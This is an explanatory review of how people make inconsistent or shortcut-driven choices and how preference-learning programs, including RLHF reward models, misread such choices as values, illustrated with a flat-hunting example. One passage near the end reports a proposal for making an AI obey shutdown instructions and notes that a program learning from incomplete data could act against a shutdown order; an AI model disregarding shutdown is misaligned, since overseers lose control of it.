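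In their experiment with 151 people, some participants instead stated what chance of winning $24 would be as good as each gamble. The riskier gamble is easier to express in this form, and these participants valued the safer one more highly, in line with their choices. An observer who had seen only the prices would have misjudged people's preferences, even though nobody had hurried them.

### From the laboratory to the supermarket

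*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found little support for measuring how consistent someone is in an experiment and then allowing for the same amount of error in their everyday choices. The researchers invited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain to make 22 investment decisions, then compared the results with two years of their meat and vegetable purchases.

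Their main score measures how far a person's choices contradict one another. Someone contradicts themselves by buying one basket when another is cheaper, and later buying the other when the first is cheaper. A score of 0.94 means the observer would have to shrink the person's budgets by 6 per cent to remove every contradiction. The average was 0.94 in the experiment and 0.95 in the supermarket, but people who scored well in one were no more likely to score well in the other.

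Among 302 other customers, scores on three experimental tasks correlated at between 0.25 and 0.41. Supermarket scores from different two-year periods correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19. Scores that correlate so weakly with each other could hardly correlate well with anything else, so the lack of a link between laboratory and supermarket scores may partly reflect poor measurement. Statistical tests could distinguish 77 per cent of the participants from random choosers in the investment task, but only 23 per cent in their grocery shopping.

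Even a perfect consistency score would not show that someone weighs the attributes. Chen and colleagues point out that people whose choices fit a utility function often follow simple rules that mimic one. For example, an investor who always puts all the money in the cheaper asset always chooses consistently.

### Three standards for a stable value

The studies so far treat values as something that a deadline or a price list might affect, but they do not establish how to recognise a value.

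One way to identify values is to look for whatever persists across task conditions, but relying on persistence alone can mistake habitual shortcuts for values. For risk, Olschewski and Rieskamp found that β stayed about the same while error grew. But in Atun and colleagues' experiment, people's tendency to weigh or not was also fairly stable, although everyone had the same weights, and Bröder and Schiffer's participants kept using rules that were no longer profitable.

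Researchers can also show people a conflict in their own choices and ask what they want to do about it. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) did this with 110 people and six axioms, general principles that economists expect rational choices to satisfy. One of them, transitivity, rules out circular preferences like those Tversky looked for. Participants could let each axiom make a choice for them, with real money at stake. They did so about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for rules that prescribed the opposite.

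The same people then often broke the axioms they had accepted. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them the conflict, they changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases and gave up the axiom in 13 per cent. In 37 per cent, they left the conflict unresolved. This standard can identify some choices as mistakes in the person's own judgment, but it can't be used to classify the choices in those unresolved cases.

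The result also depends on the axiom. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They found evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms: transitivity, and the requirement that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the others is removed. They suggest that the remaining axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out. Explaining an axiom may also influence people's answers, and *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes such experiments as involving some "education" or "preaching".

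The psychologists Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, who reported reversals between choices and prices in 1971, came to argue that people often have no ready-made preference and construct one when someone asks, so the form of the question helps to determine the answer. On this view, a price and a choice can conflict without either being an error about a settled value. Shubatt and Yang's experiment does not rule this out, because a constructed preference could also change with the unit of valuation. If people construct their preference when making a particular choice, the assumption of fixed values fails for that choice.

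But constructed values need not be arbitrary. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, Baron and Leshner (2000) compare values to concepts, which people also form by thinking, and can do so well or badly. For example, someone may agree that all apples are red until they remember a green one. On this view, reflection is part of how people construct a value, and an observer has a reason to trust some answers more than others.

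| Person | What persists | What they endorse on seeing the conflict | What they construct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes A in a hurry and B when calm, and stands by B | No ranking of A and B | B | A or B, depending on the situation |
| Always takes A from habit, but would want B on comparing them | A | B | A, unless the question draws attention to B's advantages |
| Always refuses meat and stands by it | No meat | No meat | No meat |

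The standards differ most for the person with the habit. Persistence is the better guide for predicting this person's next choice, but it makes more sense to recommend a flat based on what they would endorse, because they have to live there.

### Priorities that people call absolute

Reflection can also test priorities that people claim to hold without exception. Baron and Leshner asked 50 students about thirteen acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or building a water system with lead pipes. In 57 per cent of answers, the students said the act was never acceptable, however great the benefits. An interviewer then asked them to think of benefits that would make it acceptable.

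The students could think of an exception to about half of their absolute answers. For instance, 58 per cent had said that cutting down the forest was never acceptable, and 69 per cent of those thought of an exception. Yet they withdrew only about 10 per cent of their absolute answers overall. Later experiments found that people were less likely to insist on an absolute priority when the harm was small or improbable. A strict priority would not depend on the amount of harm, so some of these people were probably thinking of a serious violation when they said "never".

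Other priorities seem to survive. In a second experiment, 50 people could choose from a list of possible exceptions, such as saving a human life. In 38 per cent of cases, they still said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* that people reacted with moral outrage to trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. Someone who is outraged by an offer has noticed it, so a lack of time or information does not explain their refusal. But outrage also makes it embarrassing to admit an exception, so some people may claim a stricter priority than they would keep in private.

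Some absolute priorities concern what a person does rather than what results. Baron and Leshner note that people who want to protect forests often say they should not buy shares in a company that destroys them, even if their purchase would make no difference. An observer who attributed this to a very large weight on forests would be wrong, because the purchase would not affect any forest.

A person can endorse a priority rule because it is a good shortcut. Utilitarian philosophers since John Stuart Mill have argued that people who care only about consequences should still follow some rules without exception, because they are bad at recognising real exceptions. Baron and Leshner give the example of terrorists, most of whom believe they are serving a greater good and almost all of whom are wrong. Someone who accepts this argument would allow trade-offs in principle but refuse them in practice,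 even with plenty of time to think. A learner that recommended an exception because the person's weights seemed to favour it would be ignoring the person's reason for having the rule.

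## Machine preference learners and their assumptions about the chooser

Most programs that learn what people value assume that people follow a logit model. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) calls it the most common model of human feedback in this field. Chatbot developers rely on it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people see pairs of answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. A program called a reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. If the scores don't reflect what the raters value, the chatbot learns to pursue the wrong thing.

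### Fitting rewards to choices

If r(x) is the reward of option x, the model gives the probability of choosing x over y as

P(x over y) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(r(x) − r(y)))).

The number β is the rationality parameter. When β is 0, the person picks at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably the person takes the option with the higher reward. The program starts with arbitrary rewards, calculates how probable they make the choices people actually made, and then adjusts the rewards to make those choices as probable as possible.

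The reward for a flat could be a weighted sum of the walk, the quiet street and the balcony, so the program would only have to learn three weights. For chatbot answers, a neural network computes the reward directly from the text, so nobody has to list the attributes.

A program can infer only the product of β and the rewards from choices. Weights of 4, 3 and 2 with a β of 1 predict the same choices as weights of 2, 1.5 and 1 with a β of 2. The program therefore has to fix the scale, for instance by setting β to 1.

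### What the rationality parameter leaves out

Suppose the program is given the flat-hunter's weights, which are 4, 3 and 2. A's advantage over B is then −1, so the model predicts that the person takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^β). This probability is 27 per cent if β is 1 and 50 per cent if β is 0. No positive β gives more than 50 per cent, but the hurried flat-hunter takes A 70 per cent of the time. A β of −0.85 would give 70 per cent, but it would also imply that the person prefers flats without balconies.

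The problem is that β multiplies every attribute by the same number, while take-the-best removes some attributes and keeps others.

| Contribution to A's lead over B | Walk | Quiet street | Balcony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing, β = 1 | +4 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Weighing, β = 0.25 | +1 | −0.75 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Take-the-best | +4 | 0 | 0 | +4 |

The attributes that take-the-best ignores also depend on the pair being compared. If both flats are near work, the person chooses the one on the quiet street, so a program could not imitate the rule by permanently setting some weights to zero.

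A model can include both a rule and noise, as Jagadish and colleagues' models of take-the-best, tallying and weighted adding do. Each rule gives the options a score, and the model then applies β to the difference in scores and adds a small chance of a pure guess. Changing β moves a take-the-best user's share of A between 50 and 100 per cent and a weighted adder's between 0 and 50 per cent, so the rule determines which side of 50 per cent the share is on.

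A program that also has to learn the weights will change them to fit the hurried choices. With a β of 1 and weights of 12.85, 8 and 4, the logit model predicts that the person takes A over B 70 per cent of the time. In each of the other twenty-seven pairs, the person always takes the same flat, and the model gives that choice a probability of at least 98 per cent. The predictions are excellent, so the programmer would see no sign that the model has the wrong rule and the wrong weights.

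### Early attempts to allow for human flaws

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences along with their false beliefs and weakness for temptation. It represents temptation by hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides the value of something d days away by 1 + d. $100 today is then worth 100, and $110 tomorrow is worth 55. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

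In one test, a simulated character went to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once, taking a long detour on the way to the café. The direct route would have led past another doughnut shop. A program that ignores temptation infers that the character prefers doughnuts. The program of Evans and colleagues assigned a 59 per cent probability that the character prefers the café and took the detour to avoid temptation. They also asked 50 people which the character preferred, and 54 per cent said the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is weak evidence that people reason as the program does.

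False beliefs are more relevant to the flat-hunter. When a noodle shop on the detour was closed, the program also considered that the character might have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. It could similarly allow for a flat-hunter who does not know that B is quiet. But its characters always add up everything they know, so it cannot represent someone who knows that B is quiet and ignores that when choosing.

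People may also have flaws that no programmer has thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner, the step from values to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's result meant that this required extra assumptions. One version of the program was first trained on 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. Another was given no rewards but started from a network trained to imitate perfect choosers.

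They tested both on simulated choosers moving around a grid. Some chose perfectly, while others were short-sighted, overconfident, too cautious or prone to temptation. Each type also had a noisy version. The score was the share of the possible reward that someone would obtain by acting on the program's inferences.

| What the program assumed about the choosers | Average score |
|---|---|
| They choose perfectly | 67.0% |
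| They follow a logit model | 79.7% |
| Learned from examples with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from perfect choice | 86.4% |
| Learned, with neither kind of help | 2.6% |

The programs in the table all used a neural network that could only approximate planning, and in some cases this lowered scores more than learning the chooser's flaws raised them. Shah and colleagues also tried an exact planning method that assumed perfect choice. It did better than the learned planners for each of the five flawed choosers without noise, scoring between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent, but it scored 8.7 per cent for a chooser whose only flaw was noise. In these grids, wrongly assuming no noise lowered the score far more than wrongly assuming no bias.

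Shah and colleagues also assume that a person plans in the same way in all sufficiently similar tasks. They call this a strong assumption, because people may have shortcuts for particular kinds of task. The flat-hunter violates this assumption if the program treats hurried and calm choices as the same task. If the description of each task included the deadline, the network could in principle learn that the rule changes, but nobody tested this.

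### How much a person computes

In a logit model, the probability of an action depends on how good it is and not on how hard that is to work out. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, object to this and give each chooser a hidden budget of computing steps. The person follows a procedure that can stop at any point and acts on whatever it has produced by then. The probability of a choice is

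P(choice) = sum over budgets of P(budget) × P(choice given the values and that budget).

Suppose the person choosing between the flats adds up the attributes in order of importance, and the budget is the number of attributes they get through. As in Lee and Cummins's threshold theory, A stays ahead until the person reaches the balcony, so they take A with a budget of one or two and B with a budget of three. If hurry keeps the budget below three on 70 per cent of occasions, they take A 70 per cent of the time with the same weights as before. A budget can therefore explain a reversal that β cannot. This rule still differs from take-the-best, because a person with a budget of one has to guess when the flats tie on the walk.

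Jacob and colleagues tested their program on mazes and games, not on choices between options with several attributes. In the mazes, the budget was how many moves ahead a simulated character looked. The program predicted 44 per cent of moves, compared with 20 per cent for a logit model, and recovered the budgets almost perfectly. The gains were much smaller with people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to find it, the program did about as well as a logit model. In chess, it predicted 44.2 per cent of moves when players were grouped by strength, compared with 43.8 per cent for an existing method.

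The estimated computation budgets for chess players are more informative than the accuracy. They rose with the players' strength and with the time allowed for the game, as they should if people with less time compute less. But Jacob and colleagues had first learned how good each position was from a much larger set of games and held those values fixed. Chess players also all want to win. The result therefore does not show that a program can infer both what a person wants and how much they compute from the same choices.

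### A different rationality parameter for each choice

RLHF normally uses one β for every rater and every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own. A language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the program sets

β = 1/(1 + e^(−k(θ − D))).

The threshold θ determines how biased a choice must look before β drops below one half, and k determines how sharply it drops. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little effect on the rewards.

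This could help with the flat-hunter if the program knew which choices were hurried. If half the choices between A and B are hurried, half are calm, and all have a β of 1, the logit estimate of A's advantage is −0.41. Changing β to 0.1 for the hurried choices moves the estimate to −1.95, close to the −2.20 estimated from the calm choices alone.

If all the choices are hurried, however, a low β makes the mistake worse. The estimate is then ln(0.7/0.3)/β, which rises from +0.85 to +8.5 when β falls from 1 to 0.1. Because the program assumes that the person is very unreliable, only a very strong preference can explain why they still chose A 70 per cent of the time.

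Horter and colleagues generated labels without human raters, using questions from two collections designed to provoke biases. The labels marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. On the larger collection, a chatbot answered correctly 42.4 per cent of the time before training on these labels, less than 2 per cent after training with a fixed β, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted β. The improvement depended on how often the judge identified the bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge identified more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it identified less than 55 per cent of the time.

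A judge can recognise a fallacy because the question has a right answer. Taking flat A is not a fallacy, and it is the better choice for someone with weights of 6, 3 and 2. The judge also assesses only the chosen answer, not the conditions under which the rater chose it. Horter and colleagues left those conditions out deliberately. Earlier work by Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024) adjusts β to the difficulty of the task, using signals such as the time a rater spends, and they object that this also discounts raters who resist the bias. That is a good reason to ignore those conditions when the aim is to remove fallacies, but a program needs to know about the rater's situation to detect a change of rule.

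### Response times as a second signal

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use the time a person takes to choose as well as the choice. They assume a drift-diffusion process, in which evidence drifts towards the better option, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two boundaries. Let d be the difference in reward, and count a choice of one option as +1 and of the other as −1. With their settings, the average choice is tanh(d/2), where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The average time is tanh(d/2)/(2d). Dividing one by the other removes the curve:

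d = average choice / (2 × average time).

Sun and colleagues wanted a program that can adapt to a new person from a few example choices, without retraining. They prove that a simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, can fail at this when it is given only choices. For some populations and sets of options, it mispredicts certain people no matter how many examples it is given. They conclude that choices alone are fundamentally insufficient.

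The theorem does not support such a broad conclusion because it covers only a single-layer network that averages the examples and converts the result into a prediction by a fixed linear formula. No linear formula can undo the curve in tanh for everyone, but other methods can. If a person follows a logit model, how often they choose each option is enough to work out the difference in reward, without response times.

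Response times may still help a program that has few examples. In simulations with a larger network, GPT-2, including response times raised accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4 to 87.5 per cent but lowered it for familiar kinds from 92.5 to 90.5 per cent. Sun and colleagues also used data from 42 people who chose between two pairs of foods, knowing that they would receive one food at random from the pair they chose. With sixteen example choices, response times raised accuracy for people outside the training group from 63.1 to 70.5 per cent.

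A deadline could mislead this program, because the formula assumes that the boundaries are fixed. If a person in a hurry decides on half as much evidence, the ratio of average choice to average time doubles, and the program would infer that the person now cares twice as much about every attribute. In this model, response times, like β, only measure how strong a preference is. Atun and colleagues, by contrast, used response times to test whether people were weighing attributes.

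### Choosers who forget

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who have poor memories but choose well given what they remember. Their simulated users had to look at an object in one room of a maze and then walk to the exit marked with the same object. At every step, a user could lose each memory of having seen the object, with a probability that varied by user. Those with a 40 per cent chance of forgetting looked at the object for longer. Those with a 70 per cent chance sometimes walked back to check, and those who forgot at once guessed.

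The program estimated each user's probability of forgetting from their movements, with an average error below 0.01 after 100 steps. An assistant that used these estimates mostly left alone the users who had good memories. It gave moderately forgetful users reminders and some directions, and gave the most forgetful users mainly directions.

If a flat-hunter read that B is quiet and then forgot, they would likewise need only a reminder. But Zhu and colleagues' program could not infer which flat a person would like, because its users' goals were specified in advance and it inferred only how well they remembered.

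### Choosers with known instructions

Nobody can look up a person's true values to check whether a program has inferred them correctly. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, partly avoid this problem by using language models as the choosers and telling them what to value. They wrote instructions based on 23 profiles and gave them to three models, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. Each profile divided its weight among money, equality between the players and the environment, and some also specified how much the partner's money should count. The models then played three games against a scripted partner. In one game, contributing tokens reduced a player's own earnings but raised the total.

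The program estimated the weights together with several possible flaws in decision-making. Its main equation is

P(choice) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P(choice when planning to the end) + ω × P(choice when looking one step ahead)] + ε / number of options.

Here ω is the share of decisions that look only one step ahead and ε is the share of pure guesses. Both kinds of planning use a logit model with the same β. The program also allows for discounting later rounds and for a tendency to repeat the previous action.

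Of these models, this one comes closest to including a change of rule. Replacing its two kinds of planning with weighted adding and take-the-best would give the mixture model that psychologists use. But its chooser weighs all the outcomes under both kinds of planning, and only the number of rounds considered changes.

The correlation between the estimated and instructed weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the game. The program recovered extreme profiles better than moderate ones. When the instructed weight on money was one third, the average estimate was 0.47, and when it was one half, 0.48. For models told to care only about the environment, the average estimated weight on it was 0.99 in one game, 0.88 in another and 0.42 in the third.

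Such gaps could mean that the program estimated the weights badly or that the language models did not follow their instructions. The estimated weights predicted new choices better than the instructed weights did, even when the program could adjust the flaws for both sets, so some of the gap probably comes from the models not following their instructions. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making.

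They also tested the models without instructions and found a change that looks much like the flat-hunter's. In fifteen separate choice tasks, such as dividing money, the models gave a partner's payoff about as much weight as their own, but in the games they gave it almost none. The difference persisted in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so planning depth cannot fully explain it.

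A change of rule might explain this result. The models may have weighed both payoffs in the simpler tasks but decided by their own payoff when several outcomes were at stake. Because Abels and colleagues' program assumes weighing throughout, it would report this change as a lower weight on the partner. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the task presents them, which would help test this explanation.

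None of the programs described here models a switch between weighing and priority rules.

| Work | What can vary besides the values | Whose choices |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | False beliefs, temptation, noise | Simulated characters |
| Shah and colleagues | The planner, if it is the same in similar tasks | Simulated characters |
| Jacob and colleagues | Amount of computation | Simulated characters and people playing games |
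| Horter and colleagues | Noise, separately for each choice | Simulated raters |
| Sun and colleagues | Noise, with response times as extra evidence | Simulated people and 42 real ones |
| Zhu and colleagues | Memory and the beliefs that depend on it | Simulated users |
| Abels and colleagues | Planning depth, discounting, repetition, noise | Three language models |

### The people who rate chatbot answers

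How much this omission matters for chatbots depends on whether raters switch rules. They have reason to, because comparing two long answers properly means checking the accuracy, completeness and tone of both, and a tired rater could save a lot of effort by choosing the longer or more confident one. There appears to be no published study of whether raters switch rules depending on their workload or the length of the material.

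Researchers have measured how consistently people choose. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated their judgments after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9 per cent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better.

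A simple noise model can explain the overall figure. If raters favour one answer 80 per cent of the time, independently on each occasion, they will agree with themselves in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of comparisons. But raters who weigh attributes on 80 per cent of occasions, and otherwise use a priority rule that favours the other answer, will agree with themselves just as often. The researchers dealt with the inconsistency by testing their models only on strong preferences. This makes the data less noisy, but it would not exclude raters who look at one attribute, see a large difference and call one answer much better.

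Raters may not be able to report that they have switched rules. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), raters did not notice when the experimenters presented an answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Reward models trained on the resulting labels showed no visible change on standard quality measures. If those measures can miss labels that contradict the raters' choices, they could easily miss a change in the rule raters used to choose.

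## How a learner can separate values from task conditions

A learner that knows which choices were hurried can test whether a priority is a value or a shortcut. Suppose someone keeps taking flat A, which has the short walk to work, over flat B, which has the quiet street and the balcony. The learner considers whether this person gives the walk strict priority or switches between rules. In the switching explanation, the person's weights are 4 for the walk, 3 for the quiet street and 2 for the balcony, so B suits them better. However, they use take-the-best for 70 per cent of hurried choices and 10 per cent of calm ones, and weighted adding for the rest. Under either explanation, they choose against their rule 5 per cent of the time.

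### Five hurried choices and one calm one

Under strict priority, the person takes A with probability 0.95, hurried or not. Under switching, the probabilities are

hurried: 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68

calm: 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14.

Suppose the learner starts with even odds. By Bayes' theorem, each choice multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two explanations. A hurried choice of A multiplies the odds of strict priority by 0.95/0.68, or about 1.4. Five of them bring the odds to 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84 per cent. A single calm choice of A would raise the odds from even to 6.8 to 1, because its ratio is 0.95/0.14.

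If the person then takes B on a free afternoon, the odds of strict priority are multiplied by 0.05/0.86, and its probability drops to 24 per cent. A second calm choice of B would bring it below 2 per cent.

A learner that ignores switching would expect someone with weights of 4, 3 and 2 to choose A only 5 per cent of the time, even in a hurry. Each hurried choice of A therefore multiplies the odds against those weights by 19, and after five such choices the odds reach about 2.5 million to 1. The calm choice of B lowers the odds only to 130,000 to 1, so the learner would treat it as a mistake. As with the pooled data in the logit model, more hurried choices make the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

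Even a hurried choice of B is evidence against strict priority, with a likelihood ratio of 6.4 to 1 (0.32/0.05), so a learner that has only hurried records should pay attention to these exceptions.

### Choosing the next question

A learner that can ask questions does not have to wait for the flat-hunter to have a free afternoon. *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2024) explains how to choose an experiment by its expected information gain, the average amount by which it should reduce uncertainty. This gain is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle which of two equally likely explanations is true. The table applies this method to the flat-hunter, starting from even odds.

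| Question | Chance of the take-the-best answer under strict priority | Under switching | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the other twenty-seven pairs | 95% | 95% | 0 bits |
| A or B, hurried | 95% | 68% | 0.10 bits |
| A or B, calm | 95% | 14% | 0.56 bits |

Valentin and colleagues tried the method on people who had to balance exploring new options against sticking with good ones. Their experiments identified the best model of each person more efficiently than the usual designs did.

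An older method asks whichever question best splits the remaining hypotheses, then discards those the answer contradicts. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, show that it can perform very poorly when answers contain errors. For example, if 5 per cent of answers are errors, a learner that rejected strict priority at the first choice of B would wrongly reject it within ten questions 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40). Golovin and colleagues proposed a method that tolerates errors and tested it on people to find which economic theory best described their choices.

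A learner cannot infer a decision rule that is missing from its hypotheses, however well it chooses its questions. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) describes a program that chose questions from about 16,000 pairs of lotteries to tell six theories apart. In all six, including expected value and prospect theory, people weigh payoffs and probabilities in some way, so no sequence of questions could have led the program to a priority rule.

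Adaptive methods, which choose each question based on earlier answers, can do worse than random questions if the person changes rules partway through. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who began by weighing all the attributes and later used only the most important one to save effort. With five attributes and a change after ten questions, one adaptive method soon did better than random questions. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, the adaptive methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because they still relied on answers from before the change.

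Keswani and colleagues scored each method by how well it predicted the person's current answers, so a method whose accuracy recovered after the person switched to the shortcut had learned the shortcut. To infer the person's values, a learner has to allow the rule to change while the weights stay the same.

### Telling four people apart

There are possibilities besides strict priority and switching. The table shows four people who all take A in a hurry. This leaves out errors and holds only if the third person always uses take-the-best when hurried. Everyone who weighs the garden gives it a weight of 2.

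| Person | A or B, calm | A or B with a garden, calm | A or B, after going through everything both offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the walk strict priority | A | A | A |
| Has weights of 6, 3 and 2 and always adds | A | B (7 against 6) | A |
| Has weights of 4, 3 and 2 and uses take-the-best only in a hurry | B | B | B |
| Has weights of 4, 3 and 2 and always uses take-the-best | A | A | B |

The learner first has to record the conditions of each choice, such as the deadline, the number of options and the layout. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes a program that learns from people's choices whether they want it to shut down, which depends on whether they have just told it to. If the data leave out the instruction, the program learns whichever answer was more common and acts on it whether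 or not it has been told to shut down. Likewise, a learner without a record of deadlines would recommend whichever flat the person took more often.

A learner cannot rule out from records alone that the hurried and calm choices came from different kinds of people. To do so, it has to vary the conditions for the same person, preferably at random, and keep the topic the same. Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, had 1,964 Americans make 30 choices each about immigrants, Senate candidates and climate policies. The best-fitting rule differed between topics for 67 per cent of people in one version of the experiment and 76 per cent in the other. Someone who weighs job offers carefully may therefore choose flats by a single attribute.

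Besides setting a deadline, the learner can ask people to rate both options before choosing. When Banavar and Bansak did this with some people in a second experiment, fewer of them made choices that fitted take-the-best. More of them seemed to weigh or count the attributes, but more also seemed to be guessing.

The questions should include conflict pairs, since the rules give the same answer on all the others. It can also help to tell people what to think about. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns from human demonstrations how to carry a mug of coffee. The demonstrators overlook some aspect of the task, such as the distance to a bystander. The robot then asks them to compare movements that differ in that aspect and tells them to focus on it. In a study with 12 people, both the targeted questions and the instructions improved what the robot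 learned.

But in simulations where the teacher had overlooked only one aspect, the instructions helped at first and then made the results worse. People who attend to a single aspect give no information about how it trades off against the others, and one participant was unsure how much to prioritise it. Asking the flat-hunter to focus on noise would show that they like quiet, but not whether quiet and a balcony together outweigh the walk. The learner still has to ask them to compare A and B with every feature in mind.

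If the person keeps choosing A when calm, the learner can make B more attractive. Adding a garden is enough to make someone with weights of 6, 3 and 2 choose B. If the person still chooses A, the learner can lower B's rent step by step, keeping the difference in walking time fixed and large enough to matter. The rent at which the person switches shows how much the shorter walk is worth to them. If they never switch, the learner knows only that the shorter walk is worth more to them than the best offer so far.

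The fourth person in the table never looks at B's advantages, so no offer will change their choice. The learner can detect this habit by having the person rate each flat separately and then pointing out any conflict between the ratings and the choice. Someone who rates B higher but takes A has to decide which answer to stand by. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) measured attitudes to risk this way in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showing people where their choices were inconsistent and letting them reconsider. Pointing out the conflict directly suits flats better than starting from a general principle, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, because no such principle determines how much a walk should count.

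If the person changes to B and stands by it, the walk did not have strict priority. If they stand by A and no offer changes their mind, strict priority becomes the best explanation, though they may have adopted the rule because they distrust their own judgment about exceptions. Some people will leave the conflict unresolved, as some participants did in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment.

### Preferences with gaps and priorities without a price

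Most preference learners assume that people can rank any two options. They also assume that enough of a lesser good can make up for any loss of a greater one, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a program should be able to learn preferences that break both assumptions.

Preferences are incomplete when a person cannot rank two options. Benavoli and colleagues represent this by giving the person several utilities. For instance, option A might score 4 points higher than B on convenience but 5 points lower on comfort. To choose, the person must give convenience some weight and comfort the rest, and these weights may vary from day to day. If the weight on convenience averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the person takes A whenever it exceeds 5/9, which is about 29 per cent of the time. If B instead led by half a point on both convenience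 and comfort, its average lead would be the same, but the person would never take A. A learner that assumes the same level of noise for every pair would wrongly attribute the choices of A in the first case to carelessness rather than to the person's conflict between convenience and comfort.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend letting people say they cannot choose. In their simulation, a program that allowed for this answer recovered two separate utilities from 100 choices, up to a change of scale.

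In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people who had to choose between candidates for some benefit even when they felt torn or indifferent. In those cases, the simulated people went by the most important attribute that clearly separated the candidates. A program assumed a logit model and estimated five weights, adding up to 1, from a person's choices. It overestimated the top weight in 38 of 40 runs, by 0.13 on average. Its own choices lost only 1.1 per cent of the available value on average, but 17 per cent in the worst possible case. A modest amount of shortcut use may therefore do little harm to typical recommendations while still distorting the picture of what the person cares about.

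The program learned much faster when Flanigan and Si let the simulated people report indecision. In one setting, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions, while a program that received only forced choices still had an error of 0.16 after 100. They caution that real people might say they are undecided to avoid the effort of deciding. People in a hurry would have the most reason to do this.

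For priorities that no other gain can outweigh, Benavoli and colleagues use a lexicographic utility, a ranked list of utilities in which a lower one counts only when the higher ones tie. They want a program to obey a shutdown instruction however much it could gain by finishing its tasks. A fixed bonus for obeying might be too small, because the possible gain from disobeying grows with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would leave the program unable to compare one task with another. A ranked list puts obedience first and still lets the program compare tasks.

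They suggest building this priority into the program, because choice data may contain too few examples to teach it. That makes sense for a shutdown instruction, whose importance the designers have already decided. They can't build in a priority for the flat-hunter's walk, since the learner is still trying to find out whether it has one.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents an earlier method that learns a ranked list of priorities from choices, even inconsistent ones. It searches for the list that reproduces the choices most accurately. Given only hurried choices, it could rank the walk first whether that ranking reflects the person's values or only a lack of time.

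### If the assumed shares are wrong

The flat-hunter's shares of 70 and 10 per cent are made up, and a real learner would have to estimate them. Suppose it starts by treating every share from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for hurried choices. Five hurried choices of A then favour strict priority by 5.7 to 1, almost the same odds as before. After twenty, the odds are only 20 to 1, whereas a learner sure of the 70 per cent figure would have reached 800 to 1. If the person always uses take-the-best in a hurry, hurried choices of A cannot distinguish the explanations.

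People also use shortcuts without time pressure. Banavar and Bansak report no deadline in their experiments, yet take-the-best was the most common classification, covering 54 per cent of people when the options differed on every attribute and 45 per cent when they tied on some. Their model also puts people who weigh attributes very unequally in this group. But the group as a whole answered faster than the weighers, and only this group slowed down when there were ties, as people would if a tie made them move on to another attribute.

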